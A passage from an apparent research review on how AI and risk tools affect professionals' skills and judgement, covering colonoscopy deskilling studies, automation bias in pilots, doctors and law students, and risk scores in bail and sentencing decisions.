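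There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for other changes between the autumn and the winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. Tired or hurried doctors miss things, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

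The winter patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that the clinics hadn't recorded. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the biggest drops. This can happen without any change in skill, because unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

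Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations that winter, compared with 28.4% in the autumn without AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but we would also expect it if the winter patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were overworked. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whom it had already weakened. Data from similar clinics that had no AI that winter would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

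A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of successes and failures to show whether doctors were getting better or worse. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The study excluded novices. An approving editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, pointed out that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

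In a letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, the British doctors Henry and East (2026) noted that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without AI. They suggested that AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 16 cancers found with AI and 31 without, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for a marker to make much difference. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching had missed.

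The reply is convincing for high-grade adenomas, which are less advanced than cancers. Doctors found 72 with AI and 79 without it, in equal numbers of patients. The published percentages (3.0% and 4.6%) make the gap look much bigger, but they seem to be shares of all growths found, and AI adds many small ones to that total. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, and Okumura's team accepted that their results call for caution.

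The exchange also raises a doubt about the detection rate itself, which counts an examination as a success whether the doctor found a tiny adenoma or a large one. A doctor's rate could hold steady while she got worse at finding the adenomas that matter most, or it could fall with little harm to patients. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. (Mori had also worked on the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without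 it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of the improvement over the starting rate remained. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped that AI would teach the doctors something lasting, but using it apparently had no lasting effect on their skill in either direction.

However, the study included only thirteen doctors. For the experienced ones, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after giving up AI, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied beginners in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own. That is evidence against never-skilling, but it comes from only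 six doctors.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Because there are doubts about that study and two others did not find a decline, it seems best to treat deskilling in colonoscopy as a possibility that deserves a proper trial.

### Judges and caseworkers

None of these studies measured deskilling in judges or caseworkers, so we have to reason from other kinds of work, some much more similar than others. A benefits agency with fixed-rule software is a lot like AccComp because the software works out what people are owed, the rules change often, and the staff answer for figures they no longer calculate. A caseworker could easily forget that a step exists, as the accountants did.

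A risk score gives a judge one prediction, but she still hears the case and decides it, so she still practices most of her skills. She may get worse at predicting who will miss a court date, but not necessarily at weighing that risk against a defendant's job and family. A law clerk who has AI draft the rulings is more like the programmers who pasted in code, because he has a finished product and may not be able to explain why it works.

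Feedback is the biggest difference between these jobs. A programmer sees her code crash, and a doctor gets a laboratory report on what he removed. Judges and caseworkers hear much less about how their decisions turned out. A judge may find out that someone she released missed a hearing, but she never finds out that someone she detained would have come back. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals.

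Judges may have less skill to lose, because people learn little from experience if they never find out when they were wrong. Twenty years of bail decisions may have made a judge confident without making her accurate. If a risk score replaced such guesses, the loss of practice would hardly matter.

But poor feedback also makes a real loss of skill harder to notice and repair. AccComp discovered its errors within months because clients and the tax agency complained, and the accountants learned from those complaints what they had to relearn. If a court's judges got worse at setting bail, it would be hard to tell from complaints, because the people they jailed would complain either way.

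Deskilling is hard to study when nobody knows the right answer. A researcher can't properly score a judge's bail decisions, for example, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. It would be easier to start with caseworkers. A researcher could test them on made-up claims with known answers before the agency buys the software, then test the same people again, without the software, after they have been using it. But an agency that is excited about new software may not think to run the first test.

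### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention typing, which replaced handwriting, and automatic gearboxes. They add that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something useful. A court that made its clerks practise shorthand every week in case the recording equipment failed would be wasting their time.

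A skill is safe to lose if nobody needs it to catch the tool's mistakes, and if people can either count on having the tool or manage without it for a while. AccComp's accountants could do neither, because their own managers took the program away. They had also lost the ability to check reports they were legally responsible for, though this caused them no trouble for seven years because the program was so good.

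Some skills matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions. Any calculator can handle them, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, a law clerk may need practice at summarising case files even if software could write the court's summaries.

It helps to consider each part of a job separately. Much of what AccComp's accountants forgot was arithmetic they could have done without. But they needed to know that the depreciation differences existed and roughly how large they should be. Someone who knew that could have spotted the missing entries in the new system without being able to do all the sums by hand.

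Likewise, even if the Polish study is right that AI made the doctors worse at working without it, patients would lose nothing if the AI was always on and more than made up for the difference. There is no sign in the Polish figures that it did.

An institution may also need only a few specialists who keep the skill. AccComp's key user was a good idea, but one person is too few.

An organisation that has lost a skill depends on whoever still has it, even when the software keeps working. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this gives the software supplier more bargaining power. For a private firm, that mostly means higher bills. A public agency has more to lose, because it has to accept the supplier's reading of the law if none of its staff can work out a claim by hand.

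## Do people check a tool's advice well enough to catch its errors?

A caseworker who can still work out a claim by hand will catch the software's mistake only if she looks for it and then trusts what she finds. Automation complacency can stop her from looking, and automation bias can make her follow the software even when the case file contradicts it.

Complacency does no damage when the software makes no mistakes, so researchers have to study how people monitor a tool as well as what they decide. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey pointed out that researchers had mostly treated complacency and bias separately. They argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention, and they found both in experts as well as beginners.

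### The flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment, which she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and some gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned this half that the aid made mistakes and the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

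Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 65% of them (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They gained more on the 88 events the aid got right than they lost on the other twelve. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Apparently, people who underrate a tool when asked about it can still follow its advice when they are busy.

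Professional pilots did no better with a false fire alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone did not justify a shutdown.

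Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" signs supporting the tool's advice that had never appeared. An official who signs a form saying that she checked the evidence may therefore be sincere but mistaken. Trying to make pilots feel accountable did not significantly improve their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

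### Doctors and law students with current AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on diagnosing six invented patients. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The average includes three patients for whom the advice was sound, so the gap on the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no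 advice.

In the mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. A tool that was wrong this often would not stay in use for long, so the study exaggerates the total harm a tool would do. But high error rates may also make people more suspicious than they would be at work, so the share of errors that people miss could be higher in practice.

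In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors then saw an AI assistant's answers and sources, with the AI's own mistakes left uncorrected, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

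In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. They switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and were wrong to switch slightly more often than they were right (38 times versus 29). Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

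The dermatologists' success owed a lot to their assistant's accuracy. It was right in 171 of the cases that the doctors had first got wrong, and wrong in only 48 that they had got right. Doctors who settled each of these disagreements by flipping a coin would still have corrected more errors than they introduced. Checking well means telling good advice from bad, and the doctors did this only somewhat better than chance, accepting 64% of the good advice and resisting 65% of the bad.

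The doctors' resistance depended on whether they thought the assistant's sources, which were medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, supported its wrong answer. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the wrong one, but in 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been quicker to see support for a different one.

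Citations worked better in a legal experiment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responds and the creditor asks to win automatically. Court staff must check that the creditor's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students real files to review, half of them with an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the passage it relied on. The students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, and they caught most of its mistakes. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but that advantage could be due to chance.

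The kind of citation probably matters. A law student can check the date of a debtor's last payment by reading the highlighted line, but a textbook passage may be accurate and still not apply to the patient. The students also had up to ten minutes for each case, while the court's staff average four. Working at that pace without AI, the court had granted all 92 requests in one sample, including six it should have rejected outright.

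There is less evidence from ordinary work than from experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. More encouragingly, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from notes by doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently didn't copy the assessment wholesale, but the notes would also look alike if they had ignored it.

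### Why people stop looking

Most checks of a good tool's advice find no errors, which gives people a reason to skip them, as it did at AccComp. Checking also takes time, which employers may not allow. The Los Angeles files, for example, average about 55 pages. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. They may therefore check least in complicated cases, where mistakes can be hardest to see.

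The tool's answer often arrives before the person has formed a view, and it can then shape what she looks for. The way the tool presents its answer matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with a diagnosis from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong and gave a single diagnosis or reasoned step by step, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases. When it listed five possible diagnoses in order, they gave the wrong one at the top of the list in 63% to 80%. Perhaps a list gives the impression that somebody has already considered the alternatives. (Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistake alone, and the researchers counted any match as following the advice.)

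Having people commit to an answer before they see the tool's does not fully solve the problem, since some of the dermatologists and pathologists did this and still gave up right answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

People miss some errors because they don't know the answer either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI system passed the questions it was least sure about to people. On the questions the system had got wrong, people working without help were right only 19% of the time. When people could see its suggestions, they adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The doubtful cases that a system sends to a human may therefore be the ones where the human can help least.

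When people do have the knowledge to catch errors, showing them where to look can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. Half of their 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light beside each recommendation showing how accurate it was likely to be. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. This suggests that doctors miss some errors because they don't know which recommendations need a closer look. However, the traffic light ratings came from three other AI models, so the doctors were still relying on AI to decide which recommendations to doubt.

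### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an agency's tool decides 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who looks at every decision catches 30% of the tool's errors but also changes 3% of its correct decisions to wrong ones. She catches 15 errors and introduces about 29.

A reviewer can catch some of a tool's errors and still leave an agency with more wrong decisions than it had before. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 15 of those but also overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 28 errors. The agency now has about 63 wrong decisions.

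The same reviewer would be valuable if the tool were worse:

| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 30 | 37 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 28 | 63 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 24 | 164 |

At her skill level, the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the tool is wrong in more than about one case in eleven. To break even at a 5% error rate, she would have to catch 57% of the tool's errors or wrongly change about half as many correct decisions. If the agency bought a more accurate tool and kept the same reviewer, she could start adding more errors than she removed. A law requiring a human to review every decision wouldn't prevent this.

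It can therefore be rational to defer to the tool. When this reviewer disagrees with it, she is right only about one time in three. If she knows that but can't tell which of her disagreements are right, she will make fewer mistakes by always following the tool. Usually she can do better, because she has stronger evidence for some disagreements than for others. If she stepped in only when the file plainly contradicted the tool, for instance because it held another person's payslip, she might catch 10 errors and add 2, which would leave 42.

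Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. If the 15 errors she removes would have left families without rent money, and the 28 she adds each delay a payment by a week, the agency should keep her.

Always deferring creates a further problem, which a single reviewer has little reason to think about. Suppose the benefit rules change and the tool's error rate jumps from 5% to 20%. The agency now needs her to check the tool's advice, but if she has stopped opening files, she won't know that anything has changed. Deferring, though sensible in each case, may leave the agency with nobody who would notice that the tool had gone wrong.

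### Reading an override rate

A low override rate does not prove that officials are rubber-stamping, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. If the tool were wrong only 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of its decisions. The override rate also does not show whether a reviewer reduces errors. In the example, a perfect reviewer would override 50 decisions in 1,000, and the reviewer who makes things worse overrides about 43. A reviewer who never opens a file overrides none, but leaves the agency with fewer errors than the one who overrides 43.

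A high override rate doesn't prove that people check a tool's advice well, since it could come from careful checking or from bad judgement. This applies equally to judges who use risk scores, child-welfare screeners and benefits clerks.

Review times can show that someone did not properly check a tool's advice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits to find reviewers who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them. A clerk who approves a 55-page file in eight seconds, for example, has not read it. But taking longer doesn't show that a reviewer is good at finding errors. Testing that requires knowing the right answers, as researchers do when they plant the errors themselves.

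### Distrust

People can also give a tool's advice too little weight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, someone relies on a tool appropriately if she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly. A person who rejects all advice is no better at telling them apart than a person who accepts all of it.

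Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study missed more correct answers by rejecting the assistant's good advice than by following its bad advice, although the paper's title warns of false reliance. In 171 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and in 61 of these the doctor didn't take its advice. In 17 cases, doctors gave up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one. A patient given the wrong treatment is equally badly off after either mistake, though in medicine or law the second may look worse because the person started with the right answer.

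Distrust of automated advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, has several causes. A visible failure tends to affect people's trust more than a run of correct answers. People may also worry that relying on a tool makes them look bad. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers could revise their answers after seeing an AI recommendation. Some knew that a human-resources evaluator would see how much they relied on it, and this group relied on it less. The difference was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose reliance stayed private. A professional who wants to seem independent could reject good advice for the same reason.

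### Advice that fits what officials already believe

An official can also follow a tool's advice only when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, tested for this behavior, called selective adherence, and for automation bias in the Netherlands.

In their first experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed Dutch participants a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert, which would have suggested that people give special weight to machines.

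This doesn't contradict the flight simulator results. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with a person's. Someone can give too much weight to both kinds of advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also showed their participants the contrary evidence, whereas a busy official might have to look for it.

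The second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, again found no automation bias. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this whether the prediction came from the algorithm or from the expert, so their prejudice was not a response to the software.

Selective adherence can make the outcome unfair even if the tool is fair. Suppose a tool gives equally accurate warnings about 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority, and officials end each teacher's contract unless they override the warning. If they override 20 warnings about majority teachers and 5 about minority teachers, 80 majority teachers and 95 minority teachers lose their jobs. The overall override rate is 12.5%, which might reassure an auditor that the officials were thinking for themselves.

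In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. They suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence can change, though one experiment can't show how long the change will last.

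Dutch police officers showed a related tendency in *‘Just like I thought’*, a study in which they used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer with sound intuitions will therefore sometimes correct a faulty system, but a prejudiced officer will accept the recommendations that agree with the prejudice and resist the ones that could have corrected it.

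## What have risk scores and AI drafting done to judges' decisions?

Judges have used risk scores for more than twenty years, so researchers can study judges in real cases as well as volunteers in experiments. Most of the research is American and covers bail and sentencing. Generative AI came to the courts much later, and we know more about how often judges use it than about how it affects their decisions.

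### What the tool knows and what the judge knows

The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives a six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these with factors such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, and recommends whether to require money bail. Kentucky's checklist also covered the seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant had a verified local address and a means of support. Age carries a lot of weight in almost every score, because young people reoffend more often. A score that uses age but leaves out race still correlates with race, because black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones.

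Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the difference between a tool and a judge in a few symbols. Y is what the defendant would do if released, and X is the set of recorded facts about him. The tool's prediction is

Ŷ_M = f(X)

where f is the formula that turns the facts into a prediction. The judge's prediction is

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

where U stands for relevant facts that the record leaves out, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. The tool treats two people with the same record alike because f is fixed, but the judge may not. She predicts better than the tool only if she gains more from U than she loses to ε and to her own inconsistency in weighing X. She often can't tell U from ε, either. A defendant who won't meet her eye may be planning to run, or he may just be frightened.

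### The missing outcomes

Researchers who compare judges with a tool can't see what detained defendants would have done if released. They call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records. She releases 60, and 9 of them (15%) miss a hearing. If a tool released all 100, the number who missed a hearing would depend on why she jailed the other 40. She may have jailed them because of something that wasn't in the file, such as a plane ticket in a coat pocket. If 16 of those 40 would have missed a hearing, the total would be 25. If she jailed them because she disliked their manner, the total might be about 15, but the court's data would look the same in both cases.

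Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can estimate how often some jailed defendants would have missed hearings if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and 9 miss a hearing, while a lenient judge releases 80 and 14 miss one. Random assignment makes their defendants alike on average. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 20 additional releases account for the 5 additional missed hearings, a rate of 25%. Researchers still have to make assumptions about the 20 defendants whom even the lenient judge jails.

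### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing any money, and cash bail. In each case, chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could check whether judges agreed with it even when they hadn't seen it. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests:

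| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who didn't see the recommendation made the same choice as the tool in 659 of 943 cases (510 plus 149), or 69.9%. Judges who did see it agreed in 716 of 948, or 75.5%. Showing judges the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% alone exaggerates the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations they saw, but in this table that is the rate for judges who hadn't seen them. Much of the 69.9% could also arise by chance, because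 a judge and a tool that each chose at random, at their usual rates, would have agreed in about 57% of cases.

The recommendations affected which defendants had to post cash bail much more than they affected how many did. Judges required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. If judges had always followed the tool, the figure would have been about 36%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a signature bond as an error if the defendant went on to misbehave, and cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved without it. They couldn't tell which defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomisation let them measure the change in total errors. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group and judges give 750 of them signature bonds. Without the tool, 150 of the 750 misbehave, while with the tool only 130 do. Since the groups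 started out alike, the tool has led judges to require cash from 20 more people who would have misbehaved without it and give signature bonds to 20 more who would behave, which makes 40 fewer errors in total.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors, whether measured by missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

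The tool would have done worse than the judges if it had made the decisions alone. It would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people, especially non-white defendants. A large language model also did worse than the judges, though models have improved a great deal since 2024. The judges' advantage is clearest if we count unnecessary cash bail as a serious error, and less clear if we care much more about preventing crimes by people on release.

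### Virginia's judges had other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff, who were recommended for an alternative to prison or jail, with those just above it, who weren't. Those below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative sentence got one.

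Courts locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if this change had put more of the dangerous people in prison.

They think the main reason may be age. A 19-year-old gets a high score because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less blameworthy. After Virginia adopted the scores, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

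A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still spare him prison because of what she thinks he deserves. Researchers who treat every departure from the score as a bad prediction will therefore underestimate her. Judges also departed from the scores in a way that is harder to defend, showing more leniency towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps across the state, but the gaps grew in the courts where the scores had most influence.

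Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac interpret this as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. If judges were becoming complacent, we would expect them to use the scores more. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. They estimate that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people.

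Studies elsewhere don't settle whether risk scores help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Who gets the blame?

Judges responded more strongly in Kentucky, where a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores. About 90% of the roughly 131,000 cases Albright analysed had such scores, but before the law judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend it for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

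After the law took effect, release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 31%, in low- and moderate-risk cases. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Before the law, those just below were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. Some of this 6.2-point increase may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk labels, which some had apparently been ignoring. Allowing for this, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants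 just above the cutoff got lenient bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30-40%.

The judges already had the labels, so the recommendation should have made little difference if it worked only by giving them information. The clearest evidence that it did more comes from people accused of misdemeanours who scored 0. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

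Albright argues that this happened because the recommendation shifted blame away from judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she may face public anger and lose an election. If she jails someone harmless, nobody can prove she was wrong, because nobody sees what he would have done if released. A recommendation to release lets a judge say that she followed the law, so some of the blame for a bad outcome falls on the legislature.

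Albright infers this from a model of judges' incentives and didn't observe their motives. Some evidence from Virginia supports the inference. Risk scores there could only raise the recommended sentences for sex offenders, but sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

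Other motives would also fit the Kentucky results. Some judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, and others may not have wanted to bother giving a reason for an override. Albright's evidence counts against the idea that recommendations only convey information, but it doesn't show which of these motives was at work.

If fear of blame had made Kentucky's judges harsher than they thought right, the recommendation may have freed them to use their own judgement. But a recommendation to detain could make a judge afraid to release someone. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. One complaint was that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

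### The case for following the algorithm

The best-known evidence that algorithms could improve bail decisions comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. The law required the judges in this study to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, so their other aims should have mattered less than in Virginia. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. They used the random assignment of judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and tried a range of assumptions about those whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

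In the simulations, the model could reduce misconduct, mainly missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges did particularly badly with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their habits without their random inconsistencies.

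These results are compatible with those of the Dane County trial, which tested a simple checklist in a different court and left the decision to the judge. The simulation estimates what a court might gain if it used a better algorithm and always followed it. Stevenson and Doleac add that judges may be reluctant to jail young people even where the law requires them to consider only risk. If so, some of the decisions counted as errors in the simulation were deliberate leniency.

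*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges' overrides of a risk tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compared each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being lenient. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

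The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to have come from information the tool didn't have. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, these judges were using U while most of their colleagues were adding ε. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. In Angelova and colleagues' survey of the judges, the better ones attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

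Some judges evidently have an expertise that the tool lacks, and a court that forbade overrides would lose it. But few judges in this city had it. Those who did had no more years of experience than the others and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The study included only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the best 10% were about six people.

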